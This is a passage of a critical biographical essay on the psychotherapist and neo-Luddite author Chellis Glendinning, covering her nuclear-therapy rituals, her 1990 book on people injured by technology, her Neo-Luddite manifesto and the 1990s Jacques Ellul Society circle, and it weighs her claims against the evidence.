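# Chellis Glendinning: psychologist, author and neo-Luddite critic of technology

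## Training, nuclear fear and the turn to technology criticism, to 1987

Chellis Glendinning (born 1947) is an American-born psychotherapist and author, now a citizen of Bolivia, who has argued since the late 1970s that modern technology injures people's bodies, minds and communities. Readers of technology criticism know her mainly for "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" (1990), in which she adopted "Luddite", by then an insult, as the name for a political position. Most of her work in the decade before the manifesto was on a narrower subject, the fear of nuclear war, and several habits of her later writing began in that work.

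The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1813 to defend their livelihoods and communities. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. They first broke stocking frames in Nottinghamshire, and the practice spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire until troops and hangings ended it. In *Luddite.com*, a book-length blog she wrote in 2012 for the bicentenary, Glendinning blames the winners of that conflict for turning the word into an insult. She says the Luddites faced the loss of a way of life, as common land was enclosed and villages and families were broken up. Her history is short and sympathetic to the Luddites. The blog is also the source for most of what follows about her early life, and the only source for much of it.

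### Training and credentials

Glendinning attended Smith College, graduated from the University of California at Berkeley in 1969 and received a doctorate from Columbia Pacific University in 1984, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Glendinning, Chellis*. The entry also lists a licence as a clinical counsellor in New Mexico. Her author biography on Resilience, *Chellis Glendinning*, lists the doctorate as one in psychology and includes thirty years of practice as a licensed psychotherapist specialising in trauma recovery.

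Columbia Pacific, which awarded Glendinning's doctorate in 1984, was a distance-learning school in Novato, California. It opened in 1978 and never had accreditation, the outside check on standards that American universities normally undergo. California gave it state approval, a less demanding standard, for administration and management in 1983, but did not approve all its programmes until 1986. In 1995 state inspectors reported, among many other findings, that four faculty members who knew no Spanish had passed a dissertation in Spanish. The university disputed nearly all of the report. California refused to renew the approval, a state lawyer called the university a diploma mill, and in December 1999 a court ordered it to shut, which it did the following year. The state still treats degrees from before late June 1997, including Glendinning's, as legally valid. The inspectors' findings are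 about the 1990s, so they don't show how the university examined theses in 1984.

Glendinning, whom reviewers call a psychologist, had a doctorate from an unaccredited school and a long career as a licensed therapist. Neither biography mentions a psychologist's licence or a research post. Her authority on nuclear fear came from working with frightened people, experience that has some value but differs from measuring their fear or testing a treatment for it.

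### Mumford, the Pill and television

Glendinning traces her criticism of technology to a course on the history of the city at Berkeley in the 1960s, which introduced her to Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), the American critic of cities and machines. She recalls having to stop every three or four paragraphs to breathe when she read him. Mumford argued that art, ritual and language, not toolmaking, first set human beings apart from other animals. He also thought "progress" was a scientific-sounding excuse for practices that rulers had used to gather power since the pharaohs.

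From Mumford she took the idea of the Megamachine, a society organised like a machine, whose parts include its people, institutions and habits of thought. Mumford's earliest case was Egypt. The pyramid builders had only simple tools, but thousands of drilled labourers under one command worked as a single device, and on this view engines and computers joined an arrangement that was already very old. Glendinning's list of its marks includes centralisation, regimentation and militarism, and what people lose to it is autonomy, spontaneity and life on a human scale. (Part of this must come from later reading, since Mumford published the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* in 1970, after she had left Berkeley.)

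In a 1993 essay she argued that standing in line, obeying a traffic signal and registering for the draft all count as taking part in the Megamachine. She thought it a mistake to judge a machine by whether it serves its user, because no machine stands alone. The car, for example, brought with it an industry that reorganised American society. Her argument usefully corrects the habit of thinking about gadgets one at a time. But the Megamachine concept is so broad that it gives little help in deciding which technologies to keep, and it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it.

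Glendinning's own illnesses made the idea personal. She took the contraceptive pill and had two years of chronic yeast infections, which she attributes to its synthetic hormones. She was shaken when a physician at congressional hearings in 1970 described the Pill as "the largest experiment" on unsuspecting people in the history of medicine. She switched to the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device, and contracted pelvic inflammatory disease. She notes the irony that medicine was the family profession and her great-grandfather had founded the Cleveland Clinic.

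Glendinning's account of the Dalkon Shield is consistent with the device's wider record. Its maker, A. H. Robins, stopped selling it in the United States in 1974 after reports of serious infections, and lawsuits later bankrupted the company. Her claim that the Pill had already weakened her immune system and made her vulnerable to the infection is her own inference.

Also in 1970, while resting from anti-war protest on a maple sugar farm in Vermont, she had what she calls a vision, a moving picture of citizens storming factories. An article by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which imagined the death of the oceans by 1979, had unsettled her not long before. The last of the influences came in the late 1970s, when she met Jerry Mander in the cafés of San Francisco and read his *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978). Mander argued that better programmes could not fix television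 because the technology itself was harmful. He applied Mumford's sweeping kind of analysis to a single technology, and Glendinning says that by then she was ready for it.

### The Environmental Ritual of 1979

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Glendinning, who was in San Francisco, followed every report by day and at night felt herself "hanging from the slenderest of threads". The fear brought back memories of bomb drills at school, the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. She concluded from that week that technology can shape a psyche as strongly as family does, and that everyone is insecure in the face of it, whatever their politics or income. She also concluded that survival is partly a psychological task, and that a group is a better place than a private therapy session to work on the fear and the task, since people share both.

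She also remembers the dangers of nuclear technology as a taboo subject. Her memory has some support in the case of weapons. *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer's article on Americans and the bomb, covers the years 1963 to 1980. But "taboo" is too strong a word for nuclear power, since protesters had occupied the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire two years earlier.

That June she was due to address a women's mental health conference. She reports that she had no idea how to approach it until the form came to her in a dream. She called it the Environmental Ritual. The participants formed three concentric circles: an outer Circle of Information, then a Circle of Fear and Rage, and a Circle of Sorrow in the middle. Everyone began in the outer circle. Anyone could speak a thought or feeling about the common danger, and the others answered "So It Is". The group then chanted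 an agreed phrase, and another person spoke. The only rule was that each woman should move to whichever circle matched her state at that moment.

The procedure drew most on the work of Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, the psychiatrist known for her work with the dying, with whom Glendinning had studied. Kübler-Ross's grief work leads a person past denial, through anger, depression, fear and sorrow, to acceptance. Glendinning saw that nuclear war did not quite fit this model. A dying patient knows roughly what is coming, but nobody knew whether the bombs would fall, and everybody faced the prospect at once. Most importantly, people had created the danger and could remove it. Acceptance therefore had to mean accepting some responsibility for preventing the war, since accepting the war itself would have been absurd.

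Glendinning also drew on "speaking bitterness", a practice in which Chinese peasants publicly recounted the wrongs they had suffered to spur social change, and on feminist consciousness-raising, which she regards as its Western version. In both, people learn to see private troubles as having social causes. She had also led ceremonies about industrial people's relation to nature, where she had often seen grief and anger but had not yet tried to direct them towards politics.

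About 150 women gathered in a clearing. At first nobody moved. Then one said she had miscarried and believed pollution was the cause. Another had nightmares about fallout shelters. A third said her mother, who had worked on the atomic tests in Nevada and eaten the meat of pigs roasted by a blast, had died. Glendinning writes that by the end of two hours the whole gathering was pounding fists, sobbing and holding one another, and had formed a fourth circle, one of "kinship and commitment". A woman set her nine-month-old baby in the centre and the group sang.

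Glendinning published this account in the magazine *New Age* in November 1980 and reworked it for a psychotherapists' anthology in 1987. She organised the event herself, and her report ends with the singing and does not record how the women felt a month later or whether any of them joined a campaign. The response "So It Is", which she included to affirm the truth of each statement, makes sense as comfort. But the woman who blamed pollution for her miscarriage was making a claim about cause, and the ritual included no step for asking whether it was correct. The interviews with people harmed by technologies that Glendinning published in 1990 have the same problem.

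### *Waking Up in the Nuclear Age*

By the early 1980s the ritual was part of a larger movement of "Despair and Empowerment" groups. Work That Reconnects' *From Despair to Empowerment*, a history by the network that continues these workshops, names Glendinning, the systems scholar Joanna Macy and the activist Fran Peavey as their developers. Facilitators formed a support network called Interhelp, and Macy published a handbook in 1983. One of the organisers recalled, in an account on the website of the Association for Humanistic Psychology (AHP), that photocopies of photocopies of an early article had created the demand for workshops. The organiser disliked the word "despair" because it suggested a loss of hope.

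Glendinning published *Waking Up in the Nuclear Age*, subtitled *The Book of Nuclear Therapy*, in 1987. Its central term is psychic numbing, the shutting down of feeling about a threat too large to face. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the phrase for survivors of Hiroshima. Applying it to Americans who had never seen a bomb fall was a stretch, though Lifton did so too. According to the summary in civilresistance.info's *Chellis Glendinning*, she argues that people pretend nuclear weapons pose no real danger, and that this pretence numbs them and keeps them from acting in their own lives or in politics. Her remedy is group "nuclear therapy", in which people work through their distress and helplessness together.

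Frieda Shoenberg Rozen, reviewing the book for *Library Journal*, called it "personal and impassioned". Judging by the 1979 account, this describes the tone fairly, but it leaves open whether the therapy worked.

Macy's thinking was similar. Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025) explains that she saw despair as a sign of care and believed that refusing to feel it produced paralysis. Macy drew on Buddhism, systems theory and deep ecology, a philosophy that puts the whole biosphere, rather than human beings, at the centre. Glendinning promised more by using the word "therapy", since people reasonably ask whether a therapy makes patients better.

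### Whether the groups worked

Nuclear therapy is based on three claims: that people are inactive because they have numbed themselves, that talking about their fear with others undoes the numbing, and that people who can feel again will act. Any of these could be false even if the others are true.

There was research on the first by 1987. A chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *The Medical Implications of Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed surveys of American adults going back to 1945, along with a few experiments. People typically thought nuclear war somewhat unlikely, pictured it in the abstract as total destruction, and did not expect to survive it. Glendinning would predict the abstractness. But people may simply have neglected nuclear war as they neglect other things they consider improbable, without any buried terror. A questionnaire study of 116 people, *The possibility of nuclear war*,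 slightly supports this more ordinary explanation. Emotional response seemed to depend on how probable people thought a war was and on what they believed citizens could do about it. If that is right, a good argument that protest works might do as much as a circle of sorrow. However, the sample was better educated than the country, and the paper warns that its findings should be read cautiously.

The evidence for the other two claims is testimony. According to Work That Reconnects, the founders observed that sharing fear and anguish in groups gave people the power to act, and many thousands took part in the early 1980s. The network's history gives no figures on what they did afterwards. Many came from the peace and environmental movements, so they might well have gone on campaigning without the workshops. Testing whether the workshops made a difference would have required following participants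 for some months and comparing them with similar people who did not attend. Neither Glendinning's account of 1979 nor the network's history describes such a comparison.

None of this made Glendinning unusual among therapists of the time. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) recalls that members of the American Psychological Association backed a resolution in 1982 for an immediate halt to the arms race. In *Transcending Despair*, Norman Goroff, who taught social work at the University of Connecticut, argued that people must face their despair before they can feel able to work against nuclear weapons, which is close to Glendinning's premise. Such agreement is weak support, however. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the social psychologist Susan Fiske warned psychologists active on the issue about false consensus, the tendency to overestimate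 how many others share one's views.

There was also disagreement over method. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agreed that people had gone numb but blamed activists, whose "bombing run" tactics it said had frightened the public into paralysis. It recommended anger, love, hope and action. Glendinning's ritual makes room for anger and ends in something like hope, but it goes through fear and sorrow first. The two approaches may be compatible, since a frightening lecture to strangers differs from two hours in a supportive circle, but a facilitator who managed only the first half of the ritual would be doing what the *Bulletin* warned against.

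In a 1985 paper, the British psychoanalyst Hanna Segal described a public that knew about the nuclear danger and denied it at the same time, an idea close to psychic numbing. But *Splitting Atomic Minds* (Proctor, 2024) shows that Segal distinguished the analyst's aim of helping a patient come to terms with external reality from the political aim of changing that reality. Segal thought that overcoming denial one patient at a time could not meet the nuclear threat. Glendinning, by contrast, wanted a single group process to serve both aims. These aims can conflict, because a participant who goes home relieved has been helped but may also have lost a reason to protest.

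Later research has not settled the question. Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 records for studies of how people have responded to nuclear weapons since the Cold War and kept 256. They found renewed interest but no coherent research community. They excluded work on clinical mental health, which they suggest reviewing separately.

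## The 1990 book on technology's victims and the Neo-Luddite manifesto

In 1984 the National Association of Radiation Survivors held its first congress in a hotel ballroom in downtown Berkeley. Atomic test veterans, uranium miners, laboratory workers and people who had lived in the path of the fallout ("downwinders") came for mutual support and some form of redress. Glendinning was looking at photographs of them on a display board when she noticed one of the men pictured, Andy Hawkinson, standing nearby. Hawkinson, a fast-talking former military policeman, told her that he now believed in nothing.

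In *I am a Luddite*, the opening of her 2012 blog, Glendinning recalls being struck by how much these stories resembled those of women injured by contraceptives, as she had been. Whether the cause was a hydrogen bomb or an intrauterine device, people had trusted an institution, fallen ill, and learned of the danger late. She based her book *When Technology Wounds*, published in April 1990, on this similarity.

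### The people in the book

Glendinning interviewed 46 people for *When Technology Wounds*. She calls them technology survivors, meaning people made ill by exposure to a health-threatening technology. Some had lived at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built over a chemical dump. Others had worked with asbestos or in electronics plants, or had used the Dalkon Shield. She also interviewed "DES daughters", whose mothers had taken the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy, and people with "environmental illness", a sensitivity to everyday chemicals whose cause doctors dispute. The Publishers Weekly review highlighted a New Mexico dieter who blamed the sweetener aspartame for dizziness, nausea and anxiety, and a California couple who blamed a weed killer for their migraines and their child's birth defects.

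Hawkinson had served in 1957 on Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands where the United States had been exploding nuclear bombs since 1948. (Glendinning also places the 15-megaton hydrogen bomb test there, but it took place at Bikini.) He said the army never warned him. Twenty years later he read a magazine article about two other Eniwetok veterans who had the same ailments he did, including cataracts, heart attacks and internal bleeding, and he began to look into what had happened. By then he had children. When he spoke to Glendinning, his daughter had just married, and he did not know whether to tell her that she might have a deformed baby.

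Ricardo Candelaria grew up in Albuquerque in the 1930s, in a close, family-centred community, and joined the Marines in 1950. He watched an atomic test from a foxhole in Nevada. He saw the flash through closed eyelids, and the blast threw him against the side of the hole. Hours later, officers ordered the men towards the blast site, then turned them back when technicians found too much radiation. In 1956 he learned that he was sterile. He told Glendinning that if he had known about the radiation, he would have refused to get into the trench and taken the court martial, because then "I'd have been a father".

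Glendinning borrows the idea of a "hero system" from the anthropologist Ernest Becker to explain what such people lose. A hero system is a set of beliefs and a way of acting on them that lets a person feel useful or part of something larger. She argues that most technology survivors lose some or all of theirs. Candelaria lost the fatherhood he had always expected. Hawkinson's hero system had been loyalty to his country, for which he said he would have given up his mother, his wife and his children, in that order. He found it unbearable that the government had not returned that loyalty. He says he copes by lying to himself that he can handle it, until something "ruptures" and he has to go through it all again. In the 1980s Glendinning had described denial in people who feared a war that had not happened, whereas Hawkinson was denying an injury he believed he already had.

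The second half of the book is about recovery. According to Kirkus Reviews (1990), it covers accepting what has happened, finding a purpose in anything from God to Gaia, trusting dreams and intuition, trying alternative medicine and helping other survivors.

### What the interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to learn how people live with harm, and much of what Glendinning reports doesn't depend on medical proof. If the army told Hawkinson nothing about the bombs, he had reason to feel betrayed, whatever caused his heart attacks. A reviewer on Resilience had worked from the late 1980s for poor communities facing polluting developments, and he found the people in the book much like the ones he knew.

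It is unclear whether radiation made Candelaria sterile. A whole-body dose high enough to sterilise a man permanently would normally make him violently ill within hours and might kill him, but Glendinning's account mentions no such illness. She also places him at the Ranger tests at Yucca Flats, though the Ranger bombs went off over Frenchman Flat in early 1951, and the army did not begin putting troops in trenches until that autumn. These problems don't mean he lied, since he may have misremembered which test it was and may have been sterile for some other reason. An interview could not establish the cause.

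The evidence also varies widely from one survivor to the next. Decades of studies have shown that asbestos causes fatal lung disease. The aspartame case is one woman's account of her symptoms, and even the *Publishers Weekly* reviewer, who called the book "alarming and persuasive", wrote that the illnesses were "allegedly" due to technology. Because Glendinning groups all the survivors under one name, the strong cases make the weak ones seem more credible. But discoveries often start with testimony. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer by comparing just eight patients with 32 similar women who did not have the cancer. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other women's mothers had. Glendinning's interviews resemble the doctors' first step of gathering cases, before they made the comparison.

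The 46 people in the book also can't show how common such injuries are. *Kirkus*'s reviewer understood that Glendinning had chosen them as examples of healing. If so, the book can't indicate how many survivors recover either. In a 1993 essay she wrote that the number of survivors was growing, and that 96 million Americans lived within 50 miles of a nuclear plant, 135 million breathed polluted air, and all 250 million took in pesticides. These figures are very loose counts of exposure rather than injury. By the last one, everyone in the country is a technology survivor, so the term no longer distinguishes one group from another.

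### Dembart, Hadden and the Pulitzer claim

In his Los Angeles Times review, *She's Singing the Same Old Song About Technology* (1990), Lee Dembart attacked the book for leaving out the benefits of technology. He granted that technology had done harm and that its victims deserved help. But he wrote that people were living longer, that life in industrial countries was far better than elsewhere, and that people in poorer countries wanted the same. He also objected that Glendinning had not explained how she would feed, clothe and house the world without modern science. He thought her theme was a fear of knowledge as old as the Garden of Eden and Prometheus. He considered the suffering of thousands "a fair trade" for the gains of billions.

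Dembart was right that a book about only the injured couldn't show whether technology does more good than harm. But in weighing the two himself, he ignored who suffers the harm. Candelaria was a marine under orders and had no choice about the risk. The benefits of science as a whole are also a poor defence of the Dalkon Shield, since people could have had vaccines and clean water without it. Both Dembart and Glendinning treated technology as something to accept or reject as a whole, and Glendinning had learned from Mumford that every machine is part of a larger system. Most of the cases in the book would be easier to judge one at a time.

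Glendinning met a blunter version of the objection on her book tour, when a woman on a radio phone-in shouted that she wanted her mammogram. Glendinning compares her to a child having a tantrum. The caller, she writes, had no idea what might have made her prone to breast cancer, such as synthetic hormones, pesticides or the radiation from last year's mammogram. This argument has some merit as a case for prevention, but a woman already exposed to the hormones and pesticides still has to decide whether to have the scan, and the sensible way to decide is to weigh the deaths screening prevents against the harm it does.

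Susan Hadden (1990) reviewed the book for political scientists, together with two others on medical technology, in *Biomedical Technology and Public Policy*. She was milder than Dembart. According to the extracts in *Glendinning, Chellis*, she thought Glendinning "does at least try to offer some solutions". The main one was a Union of Technology Survivors, an interest group that would gather legal, educational and political resources and press for support payments for the injured and for controls on technology.

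The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought the union perhaps quixotic, and the *Kirkus* reviewer found the book "well-intentioned but simplistic". The payments, at least, were practical. In October 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act for uranium miners and people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests. Claimants had to show that they had been in a specified place during a specified period and had one of the listed diseases. They did not have to prove what had caused the disease, which Glendinning's interviews could not establish. Nothing suggests that her book influenced the law, but the law showed that a campaign of the kind she wanted could succeed.

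Biographical notes often call *When Technology Wounds* "Pulitzer nominated", but most likely the book was entered for the prize and not chosen as a finalist. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, only finalists count as nominees, and the organisers discourage authors from claiming a nomination just because their work was entered. A book from 1990 would have competed in 1991, when the general nonfiction prize went to Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson. The other finalists were John McPhee's *Looking for a Ship* and *River of Traps* by William deBuys and Alex Harris. The organisers publish nothing about the other entrants. A writer for Publishers Weekly (2010) searched Amazon for "nominated for Pulitzer Prize" and got 967 matches, and the prize's administrator said that some authors sincerely believed they had been nominated because their publishers had used the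 word.

### The manifesto

"Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" appeared in the March/April 1990 issue of the *Utne Reader*, an American alternative-press magazine, just before the book came out. The version that Glendinning reprinted in *technology is political*, a later chapter of her blog, is dated 1990 but is an adaptation. She added "wireless electricity" to the new technologies, dropped the Dalkon Shield as an example, and narrowed the claim that computers cause disease and death "in their manufacture and use" to their manufacture alone.

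In the original *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), Glendinning presents the Luddites as defenders of a decentralised life of guilds, villages and families against laissez-faire capitalism. She then claims several modern protesters as their heirs: Berkeley students who smashed television sets, a businesswoman who took a crowbar to a military computer, Indian villagers who wrapped themselves around trees, and West Germans who climbed smokestacks to protest acid rain. She doesn't report whether any of them used the Luddite name. She defines neo-Luddites as people who question the belief that "unbridled technology represents progress".

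The first of Glendinning's three principles is that Neo-Luddites are not against technology, which is part of human creativity and culture. They oppose technologies that are fundamentally destructive to lives and communities, and those that come from a worldview that sees reason, possessions and technical development as the keys to a good life.

Her second principle is that all technologies are political. Following Jerry Mander, she argues that people design them to serve particular interests, so they are not neutral tools that are good or bad depending on who uses them. Television gave companies a way to expand markets and shape opinion. The Dalkon Shield earned large profits when a very large generation was coming of age and the Pill had fallen out of favour.

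The third is that the personal view of technology is too narrow. Someone who says they can't live without a word processor is leaving out the workers poisoned by solvents in electronics plants. The right question is what is gained and lost, and by whom, including other living things. This question is the most useful part of the manifesto, and anyone could ask it without being a Luddite. Dembart skipped it when he wrote of a "fair trade."

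The programme that follows is much more drastic. Glendinning calls for the dismantling of six classes of technology, with a reason for each:

- nuclear technologies, because they cause disease and death at every stage of the fuel cycle
- chemical technologies, because they make synthetic and often poisonous substances and leave toxic waste
- genetic engineering, because it creates dangerous mutagens that could escape into the biosphere
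- television, because it controls minds from a centre, disrupts community life and poisons the environment
- electromagnetic technologies, because their radiation disturbs the natural electrical workings of living beings
- computer technologies, because they cause disease and death, strengthen centralised political power and remove people from direct experience of life

She wants to replace them with technologies made by the people who will use them, an idea she takes from the political scientist Langdon Winner. She thinks these technologies should be small enough to understand and flexible enough to change. Her examples are community energy from sun, wind and water, biological methods in fields from farming to defence, techniques for resolving conflicts, and decentralised social arrangements. Following Mumford, she counts techniques and forms of organisation as technologies, along with machines.

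She thinks Western societies would need a new worldview as well as new devices. This worldview would make room for creativity, spiritual experience and community alongside rational thought, and would treat human beings as part of a sacred natural world instead of its masters. The manifesto's last lines adapt Marx and Engels, replacing the workers' chains with "a way of living that leads to the destruction of all life".

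### "Not anti-technology"

The first principle and the list of six are, strictly speaking, consistent, though they look hard to reconcile. A person can oppose six kinds of technology and favour others, and Glendinning names the ones she favours.

But the principle applies only to technologies that are destructive "at root", and it is doubtful that computers are. The poisoning of workers is a serious charge against the factories of the 1980s, but safer chemicals and better ventilation would prevent much of the harm. Computers can strengthen a central authority but also help its opponents. The loss of direct experience comes closest to an objection to the machine itself, though the same objection applies to novels. Glendinning has a better case on television, because Mander had at least argued at length that its harms were built in. She gives computers one sentence in the list and a few remarks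 elsewhere.

Under the other half of the principle, a technology can fail because it comes from a worldview of reason and material gain, however little harm it does. Almost any industrial product would fail that test. The list also covers things that Glendinning wants to keep. Wind turbines that generate electricity produce electromagnetic fields, and solar cells are made with the same sort of chemical processing as computer chips. Perhaps she meant windmills and sun-warmed houses, but she doesn't specify.

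A reader who blogged about the manifesto in *Philosophy of Technology* (2009) asked how anyone could know in advance that a technology would be destructive, and what to do about technologies with both good and bad effects. The reader also doubted that people could dismantle the technologies Glendinning opposed without doing more damage, and wondered whether she meant the proposal literally. Glendinning put "Notes toward" in the title, and she doesn't say who would dismantle the technologies, when, or in what order. An authority strong enough to abolish every computer would be the kind of centralised power she distrusts.

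So the claim is true of technology in Mumford's broad sense, which includes looms and village meetings. But most readers in 1990 would have taken the word to mean modern industrial technology, most of which Glendinning opposed.

### The exchange with Marvin Minsky

In 1990 Glendinning argued about computers on the radio with Marvin Minsky, an MIT professor and a founder of artificial intelligence. She has published two accounts of the exchange. In the first, from the 1993 essay, the interviewer asked whether she objected to computers, and she answered that deadly chemicals used in making them contaminate the biosphere. She mentioned Yolanda Lozano, a worker at the GTE plant in Albuquerque who had died at 36 of a cancer that Glendinning blamed on chemicals at work. She writes that Minsky replied, "It doesn't matter."

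The second account is in *whipped into wireless*, Glendinning's early-2000s essay on mobile phones. In her wording, Minsky was describing the benefits of computers when he told her that all life would be removed from the Earth, and that "thinking" machines, genetically engineered life forms and nanotechnology would replace sentient beings. She calls this the "final disconnect", a phrase that sounds much more like hers than his.

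Each account leaves out the remark reported in the other, though one interview could easily have contained both. Glendinning places the debate on her book tour, but her note cites a Canadian Broadcasting programme that National Public Radio repeated on 26 March 1990, more than three weeks before the book's publication date. No recording or other witness has come to light, so she is the only source for the exchange. Her papers in Santa Fe, described in the University of New Mexico's *Chellis Glendinning Collection*, include audio recordings and interviews, and a tape of the debate might be among them.

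Minsky could plausibly have made this forecast. In a 1994 *Scientific American* article, he argued that robots would inherit the Earth as our children. That is more cheerful than the removal of all life, and Glendinning may have made his view sound bleaker. Minsky also liked to provoke. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls a former associate advising him not to use an outrageous remark of Minsky's unless Minsky had said it three times. "It doesn't matter" is harder to interpret without the sentences around it. He may have been dismissing Lozano's death or saying that cleaner factories would solve the problem.

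Glendinning's objections to computers in 1990 were about health, centralised power and the loss of direct experience. When she called modern technologies "out of control" in the manifesto, she meant that people could no longer understand or change the institutions that had grown up around these technologies, not that a machine would escape its operators and pursue its own aims. Even Minsky's forecast did not lead her to predict this. She treated it as a symptom, calling him a fine example of "mind/body dissociation", and then described drivers too absorbed in their devices to notice that earthmovers have torn up the land beside the freeway for the metals in a mobile phone.

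## The neo-Luddite circle and the New Mexico books, 1993 to 2005

When Glendinning published her manifesto in 1990, the critics of technology she hoped to speak for mostly worked alone. Many of them first gathered in San Francisco in 1993, where the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry bellowed "I am a Luddite!" Glendinning remembers laughter and then relief, as if Berry had broken a taboo, although she had already done so in her manifesto.

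The circle included Jerry Mander, Langdon Winner, the Indian physicist and activist Vandana Shiva and the historian Theodore Roszak. Glendinning's partners in much of what followed were Stephanie Mills, who wrote about ecology, and Kirkpatrick Sale, whose history of the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, came out in 1995. The group met for five days at a time. Mills edited the transcripts of the 1993 and 1994 conferences into a book, *Turning Away from Technology*, which ends with 78 questions to ask about any technology, according to the University of Michigan's *The Environmental Semester*. The money came from the Foundation for Deep Ecology, which Doug Tompkins, who made his fortune from the clothing brands North Face and Esprit, started in 1989, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Conservationist Underwriting a Brainier Environmentalism*. Glendinning received a grant from the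 foundation in 1993.

Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, his foreword to the conference book, insisted that no movement had ever simply hated machines or called all technology evil. He thought champions of growth needed such an enemy and would have invented one. In BackStory's *Man vs. the Machine*, the scholar Steven Jones points out that the neo-Luddites of the 1990s, unlike the originals, were often academics and other white-collar workers. He calls the environmentalists' claim to the Luddites a distortion. He is right at least about the difference in risk, since a weaver could be hanged for breaking a frame, while Glendinning's friends faced ridicule at worst.

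### The Jacques Ellul Society

The group took its name from Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist who argued that modern societies organise everything around technique and efficiency. It is unclear when the group adopted the name. In *dead zero*, a chapter of her 2012 blog, Glendinning describes a 1994 meeting at Dartington Hall in Devon as one of the society's last, and places the final one in a Washington bed-and-breakfast in 1996. She also puts Dartington near the Luddite heartland, although it is some 200 miles away. Cisler (2001), in *Where's Mumford and Ellul*, reproduces the foundation's version, in which the society formed by September 1995 within the International Center for Technology Assessment in Washington, with the lawyer Andrew Kimbrell as director. According to that version, it launched its journal, *Techné*, in the winter of 1998. Most likely the same people met under the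 foundation's name first, and the Washington office carried on for a while after the gatherings stopped. The office planned a second issue of *Techné* and a legal challenge to the federal drive to put computers in schools, but Glendinning says the journal had only one issue.

The group's best-known production was a play. Glendinning recalls in *interview with a luddite* that she, Sale and Mills worked out the plot over tea in Sale's New York apartment the day before the performance. In the play, a writer (Glendinning) tells a psychiatrist (Mills) that publishers now insist on computers. She falls asleep on the couch and dreams of a Luddite from 1811 (Sale), who asks whether his rebellion made things easier for her. When she wakes, he is still there, and he smashes the psychiatrist's computer. They had no script and never rehearsed, but the editor of *Orion* afterwards congratulated Glendinning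 on memorising her lines.

By then reporters were calling constantly because of the Unabomber. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He then offered to stop if newspapers printed his 35,000-word attack on industrial society, and the *Washington Post* printed it in September 1995. In *The Luddites are Back*, Bauerlein (1996) thought Kaczynski could have taken some of his points from Sale's books, or from the writings of Glendinning and a dozen others. Sale called Kaczynski's essay badly written but admitted in *The Nation* that he shared many of its views. The anarchist paper *Fifth Estate* was furious with Sale because he had also guessed in print, while the FBI was investigating radicals, that the paper had influenced the bomber (*The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, 1996). The case brought Sale's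 book far more readers than a history of weavers would normally get. Glendinning is oddly cheerful about this in her chapters on the period and leaves out the people Kaczynski killed.

The mockery started before the essay appeared. In *Die, Computer, Die!*, a *New York* magazine article of July 1995, Ickes quotes the editor of *Wired* as saying that the Unabomber sounded a lot like Sale. When Ickes asked Sale why he owned an answering machine, Sale growled that the question would get them nowhere. Glendinning remembers the article for sneering at her "mud hut", an adobe house in New Mexico.

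Every interviewer asked her whether she owned a computer, and she enjoyed saying no. In 2002 a friend gave her a second-hand laptop. *Beardless in Barnesville* (Glenn, 1996) describes the same worry about hypocrisy at the Second Luddite Congress, a wider gathering in Ohio, where the audience pressed Sale about the machines he had used to publish his books. Mumford's idea of the Megamachine offers a decent reply. If technology is a system that people are made to live in, one person's possessions have little bearing on whether the criticism is correct. But Glendinning had treated ownership as a fair test while she could still say she had no computer.

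### Why the group ended

In 2009 Glendinning asked Mills and Sale what had gone wrong. Mills thought the money had run out because the benefactor wanted to buy wild land in Chile instead. Glendinning thought the new technologies had broken up communities that depended on letters, meetings and telephone calls. She also blamed the group, saying that a clique had made the decisions, some members had used the meetings to raise funds for their own projects, and people had gossiped and back-stabbed. Sale dismissed the gossip. He told her "We LOST" and that no group could have stopped the computer chip.

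Mills's explanation fits the timing best, since flying thinkers to five-day meetings was expensive, though the foundation was still advertising the society's school campaign after the first issue of *Techné*. Glendinning's point about communication explains why old friends lost touch in the following decade, but most Americans had not yet gone online when the group last met in 1996. Sale was describing how things looked in 2009, and defeat alone doesn't end a group, as the peace movement's long history shows, but Glendinning agreed with him. She says elsewhere that several members won grants for narrower causes, and that more than one urged the others, for strategic reasons, to stop talking about technology. This may matter more than any of the other explanations.

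### *My Name Is Chellis and I'm in Recovery from Western Civilization*

Glendinning's most widely discussed book, *My Name Is Chellis and I'm in Recovery from Western Civilization*, came out in May 1994, while the circle was still meeting. The title is modeled on the way members of Alcoholics Anonymous introduce themselves, and the argument follows the stages of trauma, addiction and recovery.

Glendinning starts with hunter-gatherers, whom she calls nature-based people. She says they had security, leisure, shared decisions and a spiritual life tied to the land. She calls their condition the primal matrix, a healthy psyche taking full part in a healthy Earth. About 10,000 years (300 generations) ago, people began to domesticate plants and animals. She uses the fence as a symbol of this change because it divided the world into the tame, which people valued, and the wild, which they feared.

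She calls the result the original trauma, which she defines as "the disorientation we experience because we do not live in the natural world" (quoted in a review collected in Mad in America's *My Name Is Chellis and I'm in Recovery From Western Civilization*). People cut off from nature cope as trauma victims do, by dissociating, or splitting off what they can't bear and losing awareness of it. Parents then pass the damage on.

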